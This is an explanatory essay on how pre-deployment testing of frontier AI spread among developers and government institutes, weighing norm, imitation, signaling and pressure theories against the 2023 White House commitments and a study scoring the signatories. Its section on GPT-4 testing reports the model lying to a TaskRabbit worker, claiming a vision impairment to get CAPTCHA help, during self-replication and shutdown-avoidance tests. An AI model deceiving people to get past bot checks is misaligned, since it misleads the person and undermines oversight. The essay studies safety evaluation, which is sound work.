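# How pre-deployment testing of frontier AI spread among developers and government institutes, 2023–2026

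## Pre-deployment testing and the explanations for its spread

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it to users. It mainly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, though people disagree about where to draw that line. At the start of 2023, a few companies did this testing voluntarily and on their own terms. By late 2026, governments in several countries had set up institutes for it, developers had signed agreements giving some of those institutes access to unreleased models, and lawmakers in the European Union and some American states had made parts of it mandatory.

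Pre-deployment testing costs money, delays releases and can turn up results that a company would rather not have, so its spread needs explaining. Companies may have come to see testing as part of being a responsible developer, copied one another, wanted to look trustworthy, or come under pressure from governments. Scholars developed each of these explanations decades before large language models existed, in work on treaties, schools, hospitals and job applicants. Each leads to a different prediction about what a company will do if it finds testing expensive or if no one is watching any longer.

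### What testers do

The simplest capability test is a set of questions with known answers, for instance on what went wrong in a virology experiment. A harder kind tests the model as an agent. Testers give it a computer cut off from the outside world, some tools and a goal, such as breaking into a deliberately weak server and retrieving a string of characters hidden there, then count how often it succeeds. Uplift studies are the most expensive kind. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a task that stands in for a dangerous one. Tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to act for long stretches without human help.

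A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers prompted it badly. Testers therefore put much of their effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, repeated attempts, extra tools and sometimes fine-tuning (additional training on similar tasks). A developer that puts little effort into elicitation can get a reassuring result, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell that the testing was weak.

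Red-teaming is more open-ended. Red-teamers try to make a model do harm or get past its safeguards, without a set of correct answers to score against. Some are specialists in weapons or fraud, and others write programs that generate thousands of attacks. Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections withstand such attacks. Developers usually protect a model in layers, by training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts. Testers measure how many harmful requests get through these layers, how many hours a skilled attacker needs to find a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the protections), and whether a single jailbreak works for many different requests.

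Testers measuring what a model can do need a version that does not refuse requests, because refusals hide its abilities. To check whether the safeguards hold, they need the exact product that users will get, which often exists only shortly before launch. The access developers give varies. Some testers can only type in prompts as a customer would. Others may also get a version without safeguards, a view of the model's written reasoning, permission to fine-tune, the developer's own test results or, rarely, access to the model's internal workings. Time matters as much, since a good agent test can take weeks to build, and so does the right to publish the findings.

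The testers work for the developer, an outside contractor or a government. Developers' own staff have the best access and the most obvious conflict of interest. Contractors such as the nonprofit METR, which measures how well models work on their own, are more independent but depend on the developer for access. Government bodies can add secret knowledge about weapons that no company has. The two most prominent are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, until June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute). Both began by relying on voluntary access agreements, under which a developer lets a government body test its models, often before release.

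Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to biological risk, to red-team the model. It also let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, test whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The centre's staff found the versions they tried ineffective at these tasks, but they could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version. OpenAI disclosed both limits in the system card, a safety report published alongside the model.

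### The life cycle of a norm

Testing may have spread as a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor. The standard here would be that a responsible frontier developer tests its models before releasing them. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink give the best-known account of how norms spread in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They divide the process into emergence, cascade and internalization, and argue that different people with different motives drive each stage.

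Norms emerge because people push for them, and Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs. Their standard example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. Dunant had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs, who often gain nothing themselves, name a problem, describe it in a way that makes the old practice look wrong, and work from an organisation that gives them an audience.

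Once enough actors have adopted the norm, it cascades. Adoption speeds up, and countries join even without domestic demand. Norm leaders praise those who follow and censure those who hold out, sometimes adding material rewards and sanctions. Latecomers comply because they want legitimacy, want to belong, or have leaders who want others to think well of them. In the last stage, the norm becomes so ordinary that nobody debates it, largely because of professional training and repetition. Doctors, for example, learn during their training to put life first and afterwards do so without deciding each time.

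Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively hypothesize that the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before one-third of the states in the system have adopted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 to 1930, to win over twenty states, about a third of those then existing; some 48 countries followed in the next twenty years. Supporters of a land mine ban had 60 states by May 1997, again about a third, and 124 by that December. The one-third threshold is less well established than its reputation suggests, since two cases do not prove a general rule, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had yet explained why tipping happens or shown how to predict it.

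Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that it matters which states adopt a norm. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, so France and Britain, which produced land mines, counted for more than a country that had never owned one. Not every state has to agree, since the land-mine norm spread rapidly even though the United States refused the treaty. For AI, it is probably more useful to ask which developers have adopted testing than whether a third of them have. There are few frontier developers and no agreed definition of which companies qualify, so the sixteen that signed the Seoul commitments on AI safety in May 2024 may be well over a third of the field or less than a third. But if a single leading developer declines to test, that plainly defeats much of the purpose.

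Evidence of a norm of pre-deployment testing can be found in what developers say when they don't follow it. Counting the companies that test is not enough, because it is circular to infer a norm from their behaviour and then explain the behaviour by the norm. *Finnemore and Sikkink*, adambrown.info's reading notes on the article, accuses the two of "gross tautology" for inferring from the existence of slavery that people believed in it, and then explaining slavery by the belief. The criticism is right about that passage but not about their method, because Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate evidence of a norm from the behaviour it should explain, and look for that evidence in what people say when they deviate. For example, American officials who wanted to keep land mines in South Korea justified them, which they would hardly have done had they recognised no standard against it. Similarly,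 if a developer releases a model untested or half tested and its staff offer excuses, or argue that the release did not really count as a new model, they acknowledge a norm even as they break it. Silence would be evidence against a norm, at least where outsiders knew of the omission.

### Internalization and interpretive communities

The life cycle does not explain how an organisation absorbs an outside standard. The American lawyer Harold Koh offered an answer in his 1997 article *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?*. One party provokes an interaction with another, such as a negotiation or a lawsuit, which forces both to interpret how a rule applies to the case. The losing side then works that interpretation into its own laws, offices and routines, and the next interaction starts from that interpretation. With enough repetition, the outside demand becomes a habit. Koh also distinguished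 four kinds of behaviour that can look alike to an observer. A country may match a rule by coincidence, conform to it when convenient, comply for rewards, or obey because it has accepted the rule as its own, and only the last is internalization.

In testing, this process might begin when government testers ask for a model two weeks before launch. The developer's staff object that the model is still changing, and the two sides agree on which version to test. For the next model, nobody reopens the question, the company's release checklist includes testing, and an employee is responsible for making sure it happens. If the company still follows the checklist in a quarter when a rival has just launched and no official has asked for the model, the standard has become established.

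Johnstone (1991), in *Treaty Interpretation*, explained who interprets treaties using the literary theorist Stanley Fish's idea of an interpretive community. Members of such a community share conventions about what a text requires and which justifications count as good ones. Treaty practice has a narrow community, roughly the officials who make and carry out a particular treaty, and a broad one of experts and practitioners around them. Government legal advisers have a key place in both.

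Johnstone's main case was a dispute over testing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing or testing space-based missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted such defences for its Strategic Defense Initiative, announced a broader reading that allowed tests of systems built on new physical principles, such as lasers. No court was likely to rule on this. Senators, former negotiators and lawyers rejected the reading, Congress withheld money for tests that depended on it, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading. The treaty's text stayed the same throughout, and the constraint came from people who knew the conventions of treaty interpretation and would not accept the argument.

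Interpretive communities differ in power. Opinio Juris' *Book Symposium* (2015), an online discussion among international lawyers, points out that becoming a judge at the International Court of Justice takes decades, while joining the community of human rights activists takes much less time, and that the more open communities mostly cannot bind anyone. Government legal advisers cannot issue binding decisions either, yet they have great influence because states mostly interpret their own obligations. The staff who write and apply a company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them, are in a similar position because the company is the first to judge whether it has kept its own promise. If an interpretive community has formed around AI testing, outsiders should be able to embarrass a company that misreads its framework,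 and people in rival companies and in government should argue from common premises even when they disagree, as they later did about what adequate testing must include.

### Imitation

A company can adopt a practice with much less conviction than this. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of a 1983 sociology article, attributes the similarity of organisations in the same field more to the state and the professions than to market competition. Paradoxically, managers who act rationally to change their own organisations make the whole field more uniform.

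DiMaggio and Powell distinguish three processes that make organisations grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from the organisations that an organisation depends on and from society's expectations. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who do not know what works copy someone who seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Researchers at CPCRN, an American cancer-prevention research network that uses the same scheme to study how organisations adopt new practices, describe it as the influence of an occupation's members on the conditions and methods of their work. DiMaggio and Powell also propose conditions under which organisations grow alike, including dependence on a central source of resources, ambiguous goals, uncertain technology and a high degree of professionalization.

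Frontier AI meets most of those conditions. Nobody knows how to prove a model safe, the aims of testing are vague, a small number of researchers move between companies and institutes, and a latecomer can download its competitors' policies. These conditions would probably produce imitation even if no one intended it. The signs would be borrowed phrases, the same risk categories listed in the same order, and tests that a developer copies from the leader even though they suit its own models badly.

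Similarity alone, however, is weak evidence that one organisation copied another. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that many empirical researchers treated similarity between organisations as the cause of a practice's diffusion, whereas DiMaggio and Powell had meant it as a result. Two safety frameworks may resemble each other because one team copied the other, because both followed the same government template, or because both consulted the same small group of specialists. Evidence of copying must include the order of publication and, preferably, a peculiarity found in both texts that has no independent reason to appear in the later one.

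The life-cycle and imitation accounts overlap here. Finnemore and Sikkink describe the cascade as a time of imitation and treat professional training as one route to internalization. A company might copy a rival's framework in a month and come to believe in it over several years. The accounts differ on what sustains the practice at a given moment, so deciding between them requires evidence from particular moments.

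### Signaling and decoupling

Testing also makes a developer look good. The economist Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), worked out when a signal of quality is credible. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see schooling. Suppose that some workers produce 1 and others 2, and that *y* units of schooling cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. That is worth the cost to the less productive workers only if *y*\* is below 1, and to the more productive ones only if *y*\* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, then, only the more productive workers get the schooling, and employers are right to treat it as a sign of ability, even though schooling in this example adds nothing to anyone's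 output.

A developer's reward for testing is trust from customers and the public, or lighter treatment from regulators. Testing works as a signal in Spence's sense only if it is more burdensome for a careless company than for a careful one. Giving the finished model to a demanding outside tester who may publish the results meets this condition, because a company with weak protections has more to lose. Running a benchmark of the company's own choosing and announcing the score does not, because any company can do that about as easily. All of them will therefore do it, and the announcement will carry no information.

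Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how displays that are easy to produce can still survive. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, policies and programmes on paper, from its daily work. They argue that much of the formal structure exists because society regards it as proper, and that having it brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. When the approved structure conflicts with getting things done, managers can refuse the ceremony, cut themselves off, admit cynically that the structure does not work, or promise reform later, but these are all poor options. Most organisations find it easier to keep the formal policy on display while actual practice departs from it, which is called decoupling.

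Decoupled organisations state goals vaguely, leave the real work to professionals out of managers' sight, and avoid data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates, and schools count students but play down measures of learning. Formal structures look alike across an industry, while practice varies a great deal. Accreditors and trustees go along with this because they also find it easier to accept a credential than to check what lies behind it. Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith involved is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often make things work behind the scenes.

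Testing is an awkward case for this theory, because a company that lets outsiders test its unreleased models is inviting inspection, and Meyer and Rowan expect organisations that depend on legitimacy to keep inspection to a minimum. The theory can account for this if the inspection is itself a ceremony, with a short visit and shallow access, after which the company announces that outside experts have examined the model. The details of access are therefore some of the best evidence on this point. Ceremony is a poor explanation for deep access over several weeks with a right to publish bad news, but it is hard to find another explanation when testers get only an afternoon with the public version and the company gives no reason for the limit.

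### Government pressure, and what each explanation predicts

DiMaggio and Powell count state pressure among the causes of similarity among organizations, but it makes sense to treat it separately when judging the spread of testing. If a company tests because an official asked or a law threatens a fine, that is little evidence of what its competitors' behavior or its own convictions would have led it to do. Pressure can also be soft. A government is a large customer and can grant or refuse favours, so a minister's invitation to sign a voluntary pledge is not easy to decline. Pressure can also be hard to distinguish from signaling, because a company may volunteer in order to head off a law. Timing helps to tell them apart, since a company trying to avert regulation acts before the demand takes shape, while one under pressure acts afterward.

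Developers also have commercial reasons to know what their products do, and they would do some testing even without norms, competitors or government pressure. Continued testing when nobody is watching is therefore weaker evidence that developers have internalized the norm than it first appears. Stronger evidence is testing that goes beyond what helps sell the product, such as a costly study of biological risk that delays a launch and that no customer asked for.

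| Explanation | When testing is costly or nobody is watching | Wording and test design | Which promises companies keep | When the practice starts and stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalization | Testing continues; anyone who wants to skip it has to justify this | Common terms, with real argument over their meaning and changes to suit each company's models | Hidden and expensive ones as well as public ones | Grows through repeated dealings between testers and developers; outlasts a change of government |
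| Imitation | Testing lasts as long as the admired companies keep it up | Borrowed phrases and categories, even where they fit badly | Those that the copied company visibly keeps | Follows the leaders after a delay, fastest where uncertainty is greatest |
| Signaling, with decoupling | Testing thins out, while the policy stays on the website | Alike and rather vague on paper, varied in practice | Visible ones, above all if cheap; costly hidden ones lapse | Starts when trust is in doubt or regulation looms; fades with the audience's interest |
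| Government pressure | Testing continues as far as officials can check and punish | Close to the official text | Those that officials ask about | Follows a demand, a law or a threat; stops when the government withdraws it |

Companies will rarely fit a single row. For the same model, a company's chief executive may want good publicity, its head of policy may fear a law, and the researchers who run the tests may worry about pandemics. Johnstone and Steven Ratner describe a similar mixture in international law. In their 2021 edited volume, *Talking International Law*, they find that legal argument sometimes persuades and sometimes serves strategy, legitimation or the assertion of authority. Finnemore and Sikkink go further and reject the opposition between norms and calculation, because norm entrepreneurs also calculate how to change what others want.

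Companies' motives for testing also change over time. If a company sets up a testing team for show, the testers it hires still have professional standards, friends at other laboratories and a reason to defend their work when a deadline threatens it. A company that began testing out of conviction can come to treat it as a form to fill in. A single observation, such as a company skipping one test during a busy spring, is therefore weaker evidence of motive than a series of observations.

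The theories were also developed for other settings. Finnemore and Sikkink, Koh and Johnstone wrote about states, DiMaggio and Powell and Meyer and Rowan about organisations in general, and Spence about individuals looking for work. None of them had in mind a handful of rich companies racing one another with products that change every few months. The suffrage norm took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, and internalization as Koh describes it needs many rounds of dispute and settlement. Testing has had less than four years to spread, so it is hard to see how it could already be taken for granted, whatever its defenders say. But the field has so few members that one company's refusal or one government's change of mind can have an effect that would take dozens of states in the cases from which these theories grew.

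## The White House commitments, from seven companies to fifteen, 2023

### Tests before the pledge

Developers had started to test their models before any government asked them to. In August 2022, about seven months before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI finished training the model and began recruiting outside experts to test it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the experts tried early versions with few protections and versions with protections still in development. Those who worked on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate, though its answers were often too vague to use and its longer answers contained more mistakes. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was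 bad at building attacks on them. One chemist connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools, had it search for purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug, ordered one of the results and received it at home, although the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address.

The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources by putting it inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. The testers wanted to know whether this program could keep running on a rented server with a little money, earn more and make itself harder to shut down. They tried it on parts of that problem, such as sending a deceptive email to a specific person or setting up another language model on a new server. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help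 with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

The centre had not tested the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas had held the earlier versions back. It wrote that the centre would still need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before "a reliable judgement" was possible. OpenAI listed this as a next step and released the model without waiting for it.

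The centre's testing team, later called METR, published an update in March 2023 on its evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model, Claude. In an early description of the project, METR called it experimental and said it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. Two developers had let outsiders look for dangerous abilities before the summer of 2023, and most of the leading ones were red-teaming their models internally, according to KTVZ's July 2023 news report *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Government pressure does not explain these first tests well, since OpenAI began its own before ChatGPT made the subject political. Commercial prudence would explain much of the red-teaming for hate speech and bad advice, but it explains the self-replication test less well, because customers were not asking whether GPT-4 could rent its own server.

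### What the companies promised

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to impress on them their responsibility for safe products, as the White House recounted in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). By July it had a written pledge from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments:

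1. Red-team models, both internally and with outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for.
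7. Do research on social harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

In the first commitment, the one most relevant to pre-deployment testing, the companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for all major public releases within the pledge's scope, and agreed to develop a detailed testing regime that drew on independent experts. They were to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and its control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and bias and discrimination. Self-copying was a speculative worry at the time, and the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for it a few months earlier. The specialists' concern probably got into a government text because companies that had already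 worked with them were negotiating it.

*White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, summarizes the first commitment as "pre-deployment AI security testing". That is a fair reading, and White House officials described it the same way, but the commitment's wording is looser. The word "before" appears in the preamble, which describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public. The nearest equivalent in the commitments themselves is a line in the sixth about testing a model's "fitness for deployment". The companies did not agree to test for a minimum period, to stop a release if a test gave a particular result, or to let the government test anything.

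The companies intended the pledge to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed the policy, told reporters it was "a bridge to where we need to go", according to KTVZ. White House officials also admitted that some companies had already carried out some of the promises, but it was new for all seven to agree to let outside experts test their systems before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already did this, while companies that had used only their own staff for red-teaming would need to bring in outside testers under the pledge.

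On 12 September 2023 eight more companies signed the commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Cohere and Stability AI were young companies that trained their own models, Nvidia mainly sold chips, Scale AI prepared training data for others, and Palantir sold data-analysis software to governments and businesses. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

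### Which models the promise covered

The July pledge applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier. Analysts at CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, highlighted this limit within days of the announcement. The limit meant that the seven companies had no duty to red-team any product they were already selling when they signed.

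In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the pledge to cover models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This made no difference for a company that already had the best model in the industry, but a company far behind could now have a new model covered that the earlier wording would have left out.

The word "current" in the July wording could mean current in July 2023 or current at the time of each release. Suppose that one number could measure a model's overall power, and that the best model on the market in July 2023 scored 100. The first reading fixes the threshold at 100, while the second lets it rise as models improve.

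| The company's release | Its previous best | Best rival model by then | July wording, bar fixed at 100 | July wording, rising bar | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, scoring 55 | 40 | 120 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Second, scoring 80 | 55 | 150 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Third, scoring 110 | 80 | 190 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Fourth, a cheap small model scoring 90 | 110 | 190 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

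If the bar rose with the best model on the market, a company that stayed behind the leaders could sign in July 2023, release models for years and never have to test one under the commitments. This is probably why the White House changed the wording, since most of the eight new companies would otherwise have promised no testing. A rising bar would also have exempted models close to the front, such as one that scored 185 when the best on the market scored 190.

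The September wording compares a new model with the company's own previous best, but whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on how capable it is. A company far behind the leaders therefore has to red-team a new model that is its best so far, even if several more dangerous models are already on sale. A leading company doesn't have to red-team a model slightly less powerful than its last one. Both wordings also depend on *overall* power, so they leave out a model that is worse than its predecessor at most things but better at biology.

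The White House softened the testing duty in the same revision. Companies now had to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification absent from the July text. A company with a weak model could reasonably leave out self-replication as not relevant. The revised pledge covered many more models but required less for most of them. It was no better as a rule for the first company to reach a dangerous ability. But it expected red-teaming from any company with a new flagship model, including those with no prospect of reaching the frontier, and a norm that applies to sixteen companies is more likely to become ordinary than one that applies only to the leading company.

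### Scoring the signatories

The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check this from public documents. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the excerpt described. They excluded press reports, leaks and anything published after 31 December 2024, and judged each company by its flagship model on that date. They searched for documents by hand, then used an AI search service to look for any they had missed.

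Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% substantial agreement, which is a little generous. If each scorer gave points at about the final rate of 53%, they would have agreed on half of the decisions by chance, so 75.6% is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues plausibly blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. The seventh, for example, commits companies "generally" to protecting children, and two careful people can differ about what would count.

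The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated content, so 13 of Anthropic's 80 percentage points came from a commitment that did not apply to it.

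On testing the record was much thinner than the averages suggest.

| What the company promised | Signatories with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
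| Red-teaming that covers all the listed risks | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to meet the criterion for red-teaming coverage, and the only ones to meet the criterion for sharing information with government. They met the second through their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which gave it direct access to their models. Six signatories scored zero for red-teaming, including Inflection, which had signed with the first group. Amazon and Microsoft, also in the first group, had published evidence of internal red-teaming but not of external red-teaming, which the White House had presented as the new part of the commitment. The promises that every company kept were easy to keep, and some were just good marketing, such as describing what a model can do, which every company that sells one does anyway.

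The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which leading developers can copy one another's methods, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Wang and colleagues report these as two findings, but the forum's members and the July signatories were nearly the same companies. The forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which is the July group without Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, which suggests that signing early did not in itself make companies behave better, though one company is weak evidence either way. Being a large developer with competitive models explains the pattern at least as well as signing date or forum membership does.

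The paper is also inconsistent about the security of model weights, the commitment on which companies did worst. The average score is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The cause appears to be Palantir, which is listed among the eleven companies that scored zero but has full marks, three out of three, in the table of individual scores. With those three points the 16 companies have 11 of 48 possible points, or 22.9%, and without them 8, or 16.7%. The lower figure is probably right, because according to the results section no company received full marks on weight security and Anthropic was the only one with a programme against insider threats. Removing the three points would change little else, lowering the September group's average from 44.6% to about 43.3%.

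### What the scores can show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Adobe, for example, had reported red-teaming its image generator, Firefly, but received a zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks it had covered. For some commitments, what companies did could differ greatly from what they published. A company with excellent protection against spies has good reasons not to describe it, as Wang and colleagues note about model weights.

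In both versions of the first commitment, the companies "commit to publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures", so Wang and colleagues are not quite right to argue that the companies promised to publish something only in the sixth commitment, on public reporting. If a model was in scope, a signatory that red-teamed it thoroughly but never described how had broken that part of its promise. The red-teaming scores are therefore better evidence of whether companies kept their promises than the scores for weight security. But Wang and colleagues scored every flagship model, whether or not the pledge covered it. If a July signatory's flagship in December 2024 did not beat the best model on the market, the company could argue that the July wording, read as setting a rising bar, had not required it to test the model.

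The study is a poor test of decoupling, or signing commitments for show, for a related reason. It deliberately gives no credit for undisclosed work, so a company that quietly kept its demanding promises would score the same as one that dropped them. The scores are consistent with signing for show, with full marks for describing capabilities and two passes out of 16 for full red-teaming coverage, but they could also reflect undisclosed work.

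At least eight of the sixteen companies had publicly discussed how they were meeting the commitments, which suggests that they felt some obligation to answer for them. Some interpreted the promises in their own favour. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information with others, and Salesforce counted a bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) without showing that it covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims, but no signatory or official was in a position to do so with any effect. There was at best the beginning of an interpretive community, and the researchers were outside it. Anthropic had a page that listed each of its commitments beside what it had done about it, which made its interpretation easy to dispute.

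Even complete information about the companies' conduct at the end of 2024 would not show what the pledge had changed. OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 with outsiders before the White House pledge, so its high score for red-teaming partly reflects habits it already had. Both groups of signatories had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. Separating the effect of signing from earlier habits would require scores from before July 2023, or scores for comparable developers that never signed, such as Mistral in France and xAI in the United States. The study has neither. After one year, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done. The six that replied could point to more red-teaming, watermarking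 and safety research, but had less to show on sharing information and public reporting. These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't show whether the companies would have done less without the pledge.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had been through something similar. In the 1980s the American public's opinion of chemical companies collapsed, above all after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes contained over a hundred management practices but no targets for pollution. Members assessed themselves once a year, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling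 short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had worked. They had a measure of conduct that companies did not write for publicity, and researchers studying AI lack such a measure. Since 1987, American plants above a certain size had been required to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox collected the reports of 3,606 plants for 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They measured each plant's performance as the difference between its emissions and those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. They also measured how well known the companies were by asking business students which names they recognised.

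Companies were more likely to join if they were large, well known, focused on chemicals or more polluting. Members improved no faster than non-members. In one type of analysis they improved more slowly. In another, which compares each plant or company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant, and King and Lenox warn against concluding that the programme did harm. However, the second analysis can detect an effect only through companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Its improvement sped up after 1990 because non-members improved faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox wonder whether the programme had drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

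As with the White House commitments, the companies that joined Responsible Care differed from the rest before they signed, but the resulting bias runs in the opposite direction. The dirtier chemical companies joined because they had most to gain from a better reputation, so a simple comparison of members' and non-members' emissions would have suggested that the programme increased pollution. Among AI developers, the ones already doing most of the testing signed first, so a comparison of scores makes the pledge look effective. King and Lenox could correct for most of this bias by measuring how plants changed and by following companies outside the programme. They acknowledge that members may have reported emissions more scrupulously and so looked worse than they were. Scrupulous record-keeping has the reverse effect on the AI scores, because the company that writes most down scores best.

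The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme does not prove that voluntary pledges fail. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) identifies three problems with voluntary schemes: bad companies join to hide among good ones, members shirk, and outsiders benefit from the improved reputation for free. The second seems the most relevant to AI, because a signatory with a thin testing programme could put the same White House announcement on its website as one with a serious programme. The chemical industry eventually responded to its critics. Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care, said in 2002 that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later reported that members had become more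 likely to run management systems that cut the generation of toxic chemicals, and that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Barnett and King also found that it reduced the damage participants caused to the wider industry's reputation. These reputational gains give companies a reason to sign a pledge whether or not they mean to keep it.

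King and Lenox concluded that an industry scheme probably needs "informed outsiders" who can find out what a member is doing and punish it. Their example was the American nuclear power industry, whose own safety body had twice passed its findings on a plant to the government regulator. The regulator did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. AI had no such arrangement in 2023. American law did not require developers to report test results the way it required chemical plants to report emissions, and outsiders could check a company's claims about an unreleased model only if the company let them see it.

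## Britain and the United States set up government testers, 2023–2024

### Early access for Britain

The White House commitments of July 2023 gave the American government no part in testing models, but Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already sought that role for British officials. In May 2023 he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He persuaded each of them to let a new task force of British officials test his company's latest models before release.

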